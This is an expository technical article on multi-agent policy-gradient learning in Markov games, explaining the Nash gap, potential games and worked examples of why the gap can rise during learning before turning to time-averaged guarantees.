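# Why the Nash gap can rise during multi-agent policy-gradient learning, and what time-averaged guarantees show

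## What do the agents learn, and what does the Nash gap measure?

In multi-agent policy-gradient learning, several agents act in a shared environment, and each improves its own decision rule in small steps along the gradient of its own long-run reward. Researchers ask whether such agents reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of decision rules from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The Nash gap measures how far a combination falls short of equilibrium. It is the largest gain any one agent could get from such a change. The gap can rise as well as fall during learning, so many convergence theorems bound its average over the run rather than its final value.

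### Markov games, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. As Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021) present it in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, the model adds changing circumstances to the one-shot games of classical game theory and more decision-makers to the Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent that learns from reward.

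A Markov game has $n$ agents, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}_i$ for each agent $i$. In state $s$, all agents choose actions simultaneously, which gives a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Agent $i$ then receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$, which most papers scale to between 0 and 1, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, and the starting state is drawn from a distribution $\rho$.

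*Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a Markov game with eight agents, four facilities and two states, "safe" and "distancing". Each agent picks a facility, and its reward is a weight for that facility times the number of other agents there, so it earns more when others choose the same facility. But when more than half of the agents choose one facility, the game enters the distancing state, where every reward is lower by a constant. The game returns to the safe state when the agents spread out evenly. An agent that joins a crowd may therefore lower everyone's later rewards, including its own.

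What each agent learns is a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, a probability for each of its actions in each state. The joint policy $\pi$ is the product of these: the agents see the same state but randomise independently, so $\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$. The subscript $-i$ stands for everyone except agent $i$. The value of a joint policy to agent $i$ is its expected discounted reward,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

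and $V_i^{\pi}(\rho)$ is the average of this over starting states. Sun and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ in the facility game. The weights $\gamma^t$ then add up to 100, so with rewards between 0 and 1 a value can be anything from 0 to 100. Bounds on the gap contain powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for related reasons, and those powers can be large.

### Advantage and best response

Suppose that every agent but $i$ keeps its policy. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, because the others' random choices are just part of the environment. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games*, builds the main tool of the subject from this observation. Let $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted reward when the agents play the joint action $a$ once in state $s$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards. Averaging over the others'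 actions gives

$$\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_i, a_{-i}), \qquad \bar A_i^{\pi}(s,a_i) = \bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i) - V_i^{\pi}(s).$$

The second quantity is the advantage of action $a_i$. It tells how much agent $i$ would gain by taking $a_i$ once, now, and then going back to its current policy. (Etesami works with costs instead of rewards, so the signs there are reversed.)

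A best response is a policy that maximises agent $i$'s value while the others' policies stay fixed. A policy is a best response from every starting state exactly when no action in any state has a positive advantage. The advantages in a state always average to zero when weighted by the agent's own action probabilities, so under such a policy every action the agent uses has zero advantage.

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium when each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, credit Fink (1964) with proving that one always exists when states and actions are finite. But Etesami notes that even approximating one is computationally intractable in general Markov games, which is why positive results need games with special structure.

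### The Nash gap

For a joint policy that need not be an equilibrium, the Nash gap is

$$\text{Nash gap}(\pi) = \max_{i}\; \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i}}(\rho) - V_i^{\pi}(\rho)\Big].$$

The bracket is agent $i$'s best-response value minus its current value, which is never negative because the agent could keep its current policy. The maximum is the largest such gain available to any agent. The gap is zero exactly when the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. If the gap is at most $\epsilon$, the joint policy is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, meaning no agent can improve its value by more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. Sun and colleagues call this quantity the "NE-gap", and Etesami also uses an older name, the Nikaido–Isoda function.

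A two-by-two game with a single state is enough to compute one. Both agents choose A or B, and both receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose agent 1 plays A with probability 0.5 and agent 2 plays A with probability 0.2. Each agent's current value is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3. Against agent 2's policy, agent 1 would get 0.2 from always playing A and 0.4 from always playing B, so its best response is B and its gain is 0.1. Against agent 1's policy, agent 2 would get 0.5 from always playing A and 0.25 from always playing B, so its best response is A and its gain is 0.2. The Nash gap is the larger gain, 0.2.

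Each gain is what an agent would get by switching alone. If both switched to their best responses at once, agent 1 would play B, agent 2 would play A, and both would receive nothing.

A Nash gap of zero does not mean that the agents are doing well. This game has three equilibria, all with a gap of zero: both play A (value 1), both play B (value 0.5), and both play A with probability one third (value 1/3). Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, stress this difference from single-agent learning, where there is one optimal value and theorists can measure how far a policy falls below it. Even when several agents share every reward, their equilibria can have different values, and the Nash gap does not distinguish between them.

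In games with many states, the gap adds up advantages over time. Let $d_\rho^{\pi}(s)$ be the discounted share of time that play spends in state $s$ under $\pi$. If $\pi_i^*$ is agent $i$'s best response, its gain equals

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s} d_\rho^{\pi_i^*,\, \pi_{-i}}(s) \sum_{a_i} \pi_i^*(a_i \mid s)\, \bar A_i^{\pi}(s,a_i).$$

The weights here are for the states the agent would visit after deviating, rather than the states it visits now. An agent can therefore gain a lot by deviating to states that current play rarely reaches.

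Work on two-player zero-sum games, where one player's reward is the other's loss, mostly uses a neighbouring measure, the duality gap. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, defines it for a maximising player with policy $x$ and a minimising player with policy $y$ as

$$\max_{s}\Big\{\max_{x'} V^{x',y}(s) - \min_{y'} V^{x,y'}(s)\Big\}.$$

Adding and subtracting the current value $V^{x,y}(s)$ inside the braces splits the expression into the first player's possible gain plus the second player's. The duality gap is therefore the sum of the two gains, while the Nash gap is the larger of them. For the same starting state, the sum is between one and two times the larger gain, so a bound on either measure also bounds the other up to a factor of two. Zhang takes the worst starting state, while Sun and colleagues average over starting states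 drawn from $\rho$.

Ozdaglar and colleagues recount a 1998 proof by Harris that, in one-state zero-sum games, this sum never rises when both players move continuously towards their best responses. There is no such general guarantee for agents that follow gradients.

### Independent learning and two update rules

Independent learning means that each agent updates its own policy from its own rewards or gradients, without coordinating with the others. In centralised methods, by contrast, one controller optimises all policies together. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, define a protocol for independent learning with two players. In each episode, the players choose their policies separately and play. Each observes the states and its own actions and rewards, but not the other's actions. Each may store only a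 constant number of past episodes, which stops the players from using their moves to reconstruct the whole game in memory and then solving it privately.

Much of the appeal of separate policies is that they scale well. In the facility game, eight agents with four actions each have 4⁸ = 65,536 joint actions in every state, but their separate policies need only 32 probabilities per state. The drawback is that each agent treats its environment as fixed, even though the problem it is solving changes as the others learn.

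The first of the two standard updates is projected policy gradient. Each agent adds a multiple $\eta$ (the step size) of the gradient of its own value to its table of probabilities, and then projects the result back to the nearest valid probabilities:

$$\pi_i^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i^{t} + \eta\, \nabla_{\pi_i} V_i^{\pi^t}(\rho)\big).$$

The gradient entry for action $a_i$ in state $s$ is $\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)$ times $d_\rho^{\pi}(s)/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $d_\rho^{\pi}(s)$ makes learning slow in states the agents rarely visit. Ding and colleagues drop this factor in their variant and step along $\bar Q_i$ directly.

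The second is natural policy gradient, or NPG. Here each agent stores a real-valued score for every state and action, and turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The plain gradient with respect to a score is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma} d_\rho^{\pi}(s)\, \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, \bar A_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)$. NPG multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly the action probabilities respond to the scores, and this removes the factors $d_\rho^{\pi}(s)$ and $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$. Zhang and colleagues show that the result is a simple rule for the probabilities themselves:

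$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a_i \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_i^{t}(a_i \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\, \bar A_i^{\pi^t}(s,a_i)\Big).$$

Actions with positive advantage gain weight, actions with negative advantage lose it, and the agent rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In a one-state game there is no future to discount. The advantage then differs from the expected reward $\bar r_i(a_i)$ only by a constant, which the rescaling removes, and the rule becomes

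$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a_i) \;\propto\; \pi_i^{t}(a_i)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, \bar r_i^{\,t}(a_i)\big),$$

which is the multiplicative-weights algorithm of online learning.

One step in the two-by-two game, with $\eta = 0.5$, shows how the rules differ. Agent 2 plays A with probability 0.2, and A earns it 0.25 more reward than its other action. Projected gradient raises that probability to about 0.26, and NPG raises it to about 0.22. The projected step depends only on the difference in reward, while the NPG step is also smaller when the action's current probability is low. If agent 2 had started with A at 0.001, the projected step would still have added about 0.06, but the NPG step only about 0.0001.

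These formulas assume exact gradients, and many of the theorems assume an oracle that supplies them. In practice, an agent estimates its gradient from play. The estimator that Daskalakis and colleagues use multiplies an episode's total reward by the gradient of the log-probabilities of the agent's own actions, so the agent needs no information about the other agents' policies.

### Potential games, with and without states

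Much of the theory of averaged gaps concerns games in which a single function tracks every agent's incentives. A one-state game is a potential game if there is a function $\phi$ of the joint action such that, whenever one agent alone changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as $\phi$:

$$\Delta_i\, r_i = \Delta_i\, \phi,$$

where $\Delta_i$ stands for the change that results when agent $i$ switches and the others stay put. Games with identical rewards qualify at once, with the shared reward as the potential. Congestion games are the classic case in which interests differ. Drivers choose among roads, and the delay on a road depends only on how many drivers use it. Robert Rosenthal found the potential in 1973: for each road, add up the delay with one driver, with two drivers, and so on up to the current number, and then sum over roads. A driver who leaves a road removes the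 last term of that road's sum, which is the delay she was suffering. Joining another road adds one term there, which is the delay she will now suffer. The potential changes by the difference, which is her own change in delay. (Delays are costs, so the potential in terms of reward is minus this sum.)

A Markov potential game carries the same condition over to long-run values. There must be a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy and the starting state such that

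$$\Delta_i\, V_i(s) = \Delta_i\, \Phi(s)$$

for every agent and every starting state, where $\Delta_i$ is now the change that results when agent $i$ alone replaces its policy with any other. Sun and colleagues also require $\Phi$ to be the discounted sum of some one-step function $\phi(s,a)$. Etesami relaxes the equation and lets the two sides differ by up to $\alpha$. With costs between 0 and 1 every Markov game satisfies that for $\alpha = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so the relaxed notion has content only when $\alpha$ is small.

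A Markov game can be a potential game at every state without being a Markov potential game. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example that has two agents and two states. State 0 gives the first agent a reward of 2 and the second agent nothing, and state 1 does the opposite. Actions don't affect the rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. Actions do control the transitions. The game stays in the same state if the agents choose the same action and switches if they choose different ones. In state 0, the first agent wants to match the other's action and the second wants to mismatch, so each can exploit any fixed action the other settles on. The game therefore has no equilibrium in deterministic policies. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has such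 an equilibrium, so this game cannot be one. They also construct a Markov potential game that includes a state where the agents' rewards are directly opposed. This is possible because the next state gives each agent the reward the other has just received.

A game in which every state is a potential game is a Markov potential game if the agents' actions don't affect the transitions. A game in which all agents share one reward function is also a Markov potential game, whatever the transitions. The facility game meets neither condition, because crowding changes the state and agents at different facilities earn different amounts.

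In a Markov potential game, each agent's value is the potential $\Phi$ plus a term that its own policy cannot affect, so the gradient of its value with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of $\Phi$. Leonardos and colleagues conclude that when each agent runs projected gradient ascent on its own value, the agents together run it on $\Phi$. For the same reason, the Nash gap is the largest increase in $\Phi$ that any one agent could achieve alone, which can differ from how far $\Phi$ is below its maximum. In the two-by-two game, where the potential is the shared reward, both agents playing B gives a potential of 0.5 and a gap of zero. Both playing A with probability 0.9 gives a higher potential, 0.815, but also a larger gap, 0.085.

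## Why can the gap rise while every agent follows its own gradient?

Sun and colleagues average the Nash gap over a whole run because, in their words, the gap "is not monotonic". They give no argument for this, but a short one is available. Write $B_i(\pi_{-i})$ for agent $i$'s best-response value against the others' current policies. The agent's own gap is $B_i(\pi_{-i}) - V_i^{\pi}(\rho)$, and one step of learning changes it by

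$$\Big[B_i(\pi_{-i}^{t+1}) - B_i(\pi_{-i}^{t})\Big] \;-\; \Big[V_i^{\pi^{t+1}}(\rho) - V_i^{\pi^{t}}(\rho)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the agent's best-response value, the most it could earn, and the second is the change in what it actually earns. The agent follows its gradient to increase the second, but the first depends only on the other agents' policies. If their updates raise the agent's best-response value by more than its actual earnings rise, its gap grows even though it earns more than before.

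Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that while one agent updates its policy, the others update theirs, which changes the objective the first agent is trying to increase. In a one-state game with rewards between 0 and 1, Sun and colleagues show that the expected reward of any action changes by at most twice the total variation distance (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the other agents' old and new policies. The best-response value therefore changes slowly when the other agents' policies change slowly, but many small changes in the same direction can still add up to a large rise.

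### A single learner has a fixed target

With one learner the first bracket is zero. The best-response value is just the optimal value of the decision problem, which doesn't depend on anything that happens during learning, so the gap falls by exactly as much as the value rises. It remains to show that the value does rise. The performance difference lemma, which Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2021), in *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm*, use throughout, extends the earlier formula for an agent's gain from a best response to any change of policy:

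$$V^{\pi^{t+1}}(\rho) - V^{\pi^t}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\rho^{\pi^{t+1}}(s) \sum_a \pi^{t+1}(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi^t}(s,a).$$

Now put in the NPG update. Let $\eta' = \eta/(1-\gamma)$, let $Z$ be the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one, and drop the state from the notation. Because the old advantages average to zero under the old policy, the inner sum equals

$$\frac{1}{2Z}\sum_{a,a'} \pi^t(a)\,\pi^t(a')\,\big(A(a)-A(a')\big)\big(e^{\eta' A(a)}-e^{\eta' A(a')}\big).$$

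The exponential is an increasing function, so the two brackets in each term always have the same sign and no term is negative. An exact NPG step therefore never lowers a single learner's value, whatever the step size.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) derives the corresponding identity for the plain softmax gradient, which also has no negative terms. An earlier proof of that fact, in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), required a step size of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, which is about one ten-millionth when $\gamma = 0.99$.

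The fixed target makes the gap monotone and also lets Khodadadian and colleagues bound the gap of the final policy directly. They measure every policy against the advantages of the optimal policy, which stay fixed throughout training. After a certain number of steps, the probability of each suboptimal action shrinks geometrically, which gives the bound. This argument requires the list of suboptimal actions to stay the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that no such list exists with several learners. They have to define an agent's best action relative to the other agents' current policies, so an action that is best early in a run can become the worst as those policies change.

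### Two agents who want to match

The smallest game in which the gap rises has two agents, two actions and one state. Both agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Since they share this reward, it is also the potential. The game is an illustration, and its numbers follow from the definitions.

Suppose that both play action 1 with the same probability $p$, and that $p$ is above one half. They match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is each agent's value. The best response to such a partner is to play action 1 always, which earns $p$. The Nash gap is the difference,

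$$p - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = (2p-1)(1-p).$$

| Probability of action 1 | Best-response value | Value and potential | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.5002 | 0.0098 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5200 | 0.0800 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6250 | 0.1250 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.8200 | 0.0800 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0.0098 |

Action 1 earns $p$ and action 2 earns $1-p$, so both agents keep raising $p$ and the run moves through the table from top to bottom. The potential rises throughout, but the gap grows to nearly thirteen times its initial size before returning to its initial value.

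For two agents in a one-state potential game, Sun and colleagues use NPG with a step size of $1/(2\sqrt{2})$, about 0.354, and prove that the potential then rises at every step. Each update adds $\eta(2p-1)$ to the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. From $p = 0.51$, the gap rises for 21 steps, peaks at 0.1247, and falls below its starting value at step 34. Projected gradient with the same step size covers the same range of probabilities faster, and its gap peaks after 11 steps and reaches zero after 13. The rise has little to do with the choice of update rule, because the gap depends only on $p$, and any rule that moves $p$ gradually from 0.51 to 1 must take it through the middle of the table, where the gap is larger.

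The gap is larger in the middle than at either end because the best-response value at first rises faster than each agent's value, then more slowly. Between $p = 0.51$ and $p = 0.60$, the best-response value rises by 0.09 but each agent's value rises by only about 0.02, so the gap grows by about 0.07. Between $p = 0.75$ and $p = 0.90$, the best-response value rises by 0.15 and each agent's value by 0.195, so the gap shrinks by 0.045.

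The change in the gap is the sum of the effects of the two agents' moves. If both probabilities rise by the same tiny amount, the partner's move raises the agent's best-response value by 1 per unit of that amount. It raises the agent's current value by only $2p-1$, because the agent still plays action 2 part of the time, and the partner's move makes action 2 less rewarding. The partner's move therefore widens the gap by $1-(2p-1) = 2(1-p)$, while the agent's own move narrows it by $2p-1$. At $p = 0.51$, the partner widens the gap by 0.98 and the agent narrows it by 0.02. The two effects balance at $p = 0.75$, and above that the gap shrinks.

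The Nash gap can rise even when only one agent updates. Suppose agent 2 stays at 0.51 while agent 1 learns. Agent 1's best-response value is then fixed at 0.51, and its own gap falls steadily from 0.0098 to zero as it moves towards always playing action 1. But agent 2's best-response value climbs from 0.51 to 1, while its actual value barely changes. When agent 1 has finished, agent 2 could gain 0.49 by switching to action 1, so the Nash gap of the pair is 0.49, fifty times its starting value. If the agents take turns, each turn lowers the gap of the agent that moves but may raise the other agent's gap.

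In games with several states, the gap can also rise because the other agents' policies affect which states come next as well as the current reward. Their updates can therefore change an agent's best-response value by changing the rewards it can earn later. In the facility game, when a crowd disperses, the game can return to its safe state, where every reward is higher. An agent that is slow to take advantage of this will have a larger gap than before, even if it now earns more.

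### Mixed equilibria are saddles

The run in the table starts close to an equilibrium. If both agents play action 1 with probability exactly one half, each agent's two actions earn the same, so neither can gain by changing and the gap is zero. The potential at that equilibrium is 0.5, half of what the agents could get. Equilibria can differ in value, as Zhang and colleagues stress, so a run can start near one equilibrium and end near a better one. The gap is small at both ends of such a run, but larger in between, where the run passes through joint policies that are not equilibria.

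Zhang and colleagues also identify where the single-learner theory fails. That theory relies on an inequality which implies, roughly, that a policy with a small gradient has a nearly optimal value. In a potential game, the corresponding inequality implies only that a joint policy with a small gradient has a small Nash gap, so the potential may still be far below its maximum. Both inequalities contain factors that can make them weak.

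The agents leave the equilibrium at one half because it is a saddle. With $x$ and $y$ for the two agents' probabilities of action 1, the potential is

$$\Phi(x,y) = xy + (1-x)(1-y) = \tfrac12 + 2\big(x-\tfrac12\big)\big(y-\tfrac12\big).$$

If only one agent moves away from one half, the second term stays zero and the potential doesn't change, which is why the point is an equilibrium. The potential rises if both agents move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. The Nash gap measures only what an agent can gain by moving alone, so it is zero at this point even though a joint move can raise the potential.

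This is typical of mixed equilibria, in which at least one agent randomises. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mixed equilibrium of a potential game is a saddle of the potential whenever the potential's second derivatives, taken over the actions the agents use there, are not all zero. When agents randomise independently, the potential is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so the diagonal entries of its matrix of second derivatives are zero. The matrix's eigenvalues, which measure the curvature in different directions, have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so they add up to zero. If any eigenvalue is not zero, there must be both a positive one and a negative one. In the matching game they are 2 and −2. The argument applies to one-state games; with several states, an agent's long-run value is generally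 not linear in its own policy.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, find saddles of this kind in games where each agent chooses a number rather than a distribution over actions. In their example two agents share the cost

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac{a}{2}x_1^2 + b\,x_1x_2 + \tfrac{c}{2}x_2^2,$$

with $a$ and $c$ positive. At $(0,0)$ neither agent can lower the cost alone, so the point is an equilibrium. But if $b^2 > ac$, the interaction term outweighs the other two, and the agents can lower the cost by moving together.

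Gradient learners almost never get stuck at such points, according to Mazumdar and colleagues. If every step size is small enough relative to the curvature of the costs, the starting points from which gradient learning converges to a strict saddle (one with directions of both kinds and no flat ones) form a set of measure zero, so a random start avoids them with probability one. The theorem assumes an open strategy space, so it does not directly cover projected gradient on probability tables, where the strategy space includes its boundary. Piliouras and colleagues cite earlier proofs that mixed equilibria are also unstable under multiplicative weights, which is NPG in a one-state game.

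These results concern where learning ends, and they don't limit how long a run can stay near a saddle on the way, where the gap is small. In the matching game with NPG, the distance from one half grows by about 18% per step at first. Starting ten times closer to one half, at $p = 0.501$, delays the gap's peak by about 14 steps and hardly changes its height. Piliouras and colleagues show the same slowing in simulations of a four-player congestion game. Trajectories move slowly towards a bad equilibrium, a saddle between the best outcome and heavily congested ones, before they turn away and reach the best outcome.

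An agent that starts exactly on a saddle does not move if its gradients are exact. This matters in practice because uniform policies are a common starting point, and in a symmetric game like this one the uniform policy is the saddle. Sun and colleagues also start their synthetic experiment from uniform policies, but they draw the rewards at random, so there is no particular reason to expect the uniform policy to be an equilibrium.

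### A gap that falls, rises and falls again

The gap had a single peak in the first run, but it follows a less regular path from a second starting point in the same game. Agent 1 starts by playing action 1 with probability 0.9, and agent 2 starts by playing it with probability 0.101. They initially match only 18% of the time, and the Nash gap is about 0.72.

The path is easiest to follow in continuous time. As the step size shrinks, multiplicative weights turns into the replicator dynamic, a differential equation from evolutionary game theory. In the matching game this equation keeps the ratio

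$$\frac{x(1-x)}{y(1-y)}$$

constant, here at about 0.991, so every pair of probabilities along the path follows from the starting point.

At first, each agent moves towards the action the other is more likely to play. Agent 1's probability of action 1 falls and agent 2's rises, so both approach one half and the gap falls to about 0.047. At about that point, agent 2's probability passes one half while agent 1's is still 0.547. Agent 1's best action then changes from action 2 to action 1, so it starts raising its probability of action 1 too. The gap climbs to about 0.127 when both probabilities are near 0.75, then falls to zero as both agents settle on action 1. The potential rises throughout, from 0.18 through 0.5 to 1.

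Someone watching only the gap might stop this run at its first low point, where the gap is less than a tenth of its initial size. The agents would then be matching half the time, though they could always match.

The outcome also depends on tiny differences in where the agents start. If agent 2 had started at exactly 0.1, the two probabilities would always have summed to one, and the agents would have moved straight into the saddle while the gap fell steadily to zero. If agent 2 had started at 0.099, both agents would have ended on action 2. The gap rises even in continuous time, so a smaller step size cannot remove the rise.

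### Steps that are too large

In the runs so far the potential always rose. With large steps it can fall, and then it no longer limits the gap even indirectly. Kuba and colleagues give a small example. Two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and both receive the product as their reward. Each agent learns only the mean of its distribution. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Each agent may change its policy by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) of at most 0.5, so its mean can move by at most 1.

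Agent 1's partner has a positive mean, so agent 1 raises its own mean to 0.75. On its own, this change would lift the expected reward to 0.1875. Agent 2's partner has a negative mean, so agent 2 lowers its own to −0.75, which on its own would have the same benefit. Together, the two changes give an expected reward of −0.5625, nine times worse than before, because each agent responded to the mean its partner had before the update. The steps were too large. The reward would have risen if both means had moved by less than 0.5.

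*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (2021) examines the same problem in terms of guarantees on improvement. A single learner that limits the size of its updates has a lower bound on its improvement, but that bound is no longer guaranteed to hold when other agents update at the same time. For policy changes of the same size, a valid bound for simultaneous updates has to allow for a loss about four times as large.

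To address this, Kuba and colleagues update the agents one after another, with each taking account of the changes already made. In the example, agent 2 would then see a partner at 0.75 and raise its own mean instead of lowering it. They prove that this procedure never lowers the shared return, but the gap can still rise. In the matching game, it rose from 0.0098 to 0.49 when only one agent moved.

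Oversized steps can also keep the agents from ever settling. As another illustration, consider the reverse of the matching game, where two agents earn 1 for choosing different actions and 0 for choosing the same one. Both run NPG with a step size of 8 and start with the same policy, in which action 1 has probability 0.979. Since each agent's partner usually plays action 1, action 2 has the higher expected payoff, and both agents raise its probability to 0.979. At the next step they both move back, and they keep switching together forever. They earn about 0.04 per round, and the gap stays at about 0.94.

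Most other equal starts lead to the same cycle. If both agents start with a probability of 0.6 for action 1, the potential falls from 0.48 to 0.36 in one step and to 0.08 in the next. The cycle exists in this game only for step sizes above 4. Sun and colleagues guarantee a rising potential for two agents only if the step size is below about 0.71, so their condition is conservative for this game.

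The cycle is also fragile. If the two starting policies differ slightly, the difference between their log-odds grows by about a third at each step. Eventually the agents' probabilities are on opposite sides of one half, and the agents then settle on different actions. Two copies of the same deterministic algorithm with the same starting policy would keep identical policies at every step.

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, prove that such cycles occur in a congestion game. Two agents choose between two roads, and the cost of a road is half the number of agents on it. This is another form of the game of choosing different actions, and the learning rate they study corresponds to a step size of 5. From almost every start in which both agents have the same policy, they converge to a cycle of length two, in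 which each agent's probability of choosing the first road alternates between about 0.145 and 0.855. At either point, an agent could lower its expected cost by about 0.30 by changing its policy alone, and costs in this game range from 0.5 to 1. The theorem covers only starts with equal policies, and here too a slight difference between the agents grows and breaks the cycle.

Their second example makes one road 40% more expensive than the other and uses an even higher learning rate. When both agents start with the same strategy, play can enter a cycle of length three. Li and Yorke proved that a system of this kind with a cycle of length three has cycles of every length, as well as uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle. The learning dynamics are therefore chaotic in the technical sense, even in a game with a potential, two agents and two actions.

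The form of the update matters as well as the learning rate. Multiplicative weights has two common versions, which textbooks often treat as interchangeable. The exponential rule, which is the one behind NPG, multiplies the probability of an action with cost $C$ by $(1-\epsilon)^C$. The linear rule multiplies it by $1 - \epsilon C$. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that, for any $\epsilon$ that keeps this factor positive, the linear rule improves the expected potential at every step in every congestion game, unless the agents are already at a fixed point. It converges to equilibrium even with the learning rates that produce a cycle and chaos under the exponential rule. They note that the exponential rule also converges if the learning rate is small enough, because it then behaves like the replicator dynamic.

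Mazumdar and colleagues show that in potential games, gradient learning with small enough steps cannot cycle or become chaotic, because all the agents are climbing the same function. In games without a potential, small steps don't rule out this behavior, and in zero-sum games learners can circle an equilibrium indefinitely.

How small the step size must be may depend on facts that no single agent knows. Piliouras and colleagues study congestion games with a very large population, in which each agent has a negligible effect. The classical convergence results require the step size to be scaled down by the largest delay the network could produce, which grows as a power of the population. If agents instead tune their step sizes to the delays they experience, common algorithms such as projected gradient become chaotic. Very small steps avoid this, but they also make the agents slow to respond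 to real delays.

### Noise in the gradient

The discussion so far assumed exact gradients. When agents estimate their gradients from play, estimation error can also raise the gap, and this problem affects a single learner too. Mazumdar and colleagues model the estimate as the true gradient plus a random error that averages to zero. An individual step can then point toward lower value, even if the steps are right on average.

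The matching game shows how much a single sample can raise the Nash gap. Suppose both agents start at the mixed equilibrium, where the gap is zero and exact gradients would keep them. Each agent estimates the reward of its actions from one round by dividing the reward it received by the probability of the action it took and counting the other action as zero. This standard estimate is correct on average. With probability one quarter, both agents play action 1 and earn 1, so each estimates that action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth 0. One NPG step with the earlier step size of 0.354 then raises each agent's probability of playing action 1 from 0.5 to about 0.67, and the gap rises from 0 to 0.11. Also with probability one quarter, both play action 2, and the gap rises by the same amount. In the remaining half of cases, the agents' actions don't match, so they earn nothing and their policies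 don't change.

In this example, the jump helps the agents by freeing them from a poor equilibrium, but it also raises the gap from zero after a single round of play. Mazumdar and colleagues prove more generally that agents following noisy gradients almost surely do not converge to strict saddles.

Noise also weakens the guarantee that the potential rises. Etesami gives a lower bound on an agent's gain from one NPG step with estimated advantages. The bound is a positive term for how far the policy moved, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, minus other terms that include a multiple of the squared estimation errors, weighted by the action probabilities. When the errors are large compared with the movement, the bound becomes negative and no longer rules out a loss. Estimating from more rounds of play shrinks the errors. But even with perfect estimates, the gap need not fall at every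 step when the potential rises at every step, as the matching game shows.

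## How does a rising potential bound the average gap?

A rising potential limits the sum of the Nash gaps over a whole run, even though the gap can still rise at some steps. When the gap is large, some agent could gain a lot by changing its policy. By following its gradient, the agent gets part of that gain, and the potential rises accordingly. Since the potential has a maximum, only a limited number of steps in a run can have large gaps.

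### The averaged gap and Nash regret

If the agents hold the joint policies $\pi^0, \dots, \pi^{K-1}$ during $K$ steps of learning, the averaged gap is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \text{Nash gap}(\pi^k).$$

Ding and colleagues call this quantity Nash regret, a name Etesami also uses. Sun and colleagues call it the ergodic NE-gap. In online learning, regret is usually a total over rounds, but Ding and colleagues' definition divides by the number of steps.

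An agent's ordinary regret is the extra reward it would have earned with the best single policy, chosen in hindsight and kept for the whole run. Its averaged gap has the maximum inside the sum instead:

$$\text{ordinary: } \frac1K\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{k}\Big[V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^k}(\rho)-V_i^{\pi^k}(\rho)\Big], \qquad \text{averaged gap: } \frac1K\sum_{k}\max_{\pi_i'}\Big[V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^k}(\rho)-V_i^{\pi^k}(\rho)\Big].$$

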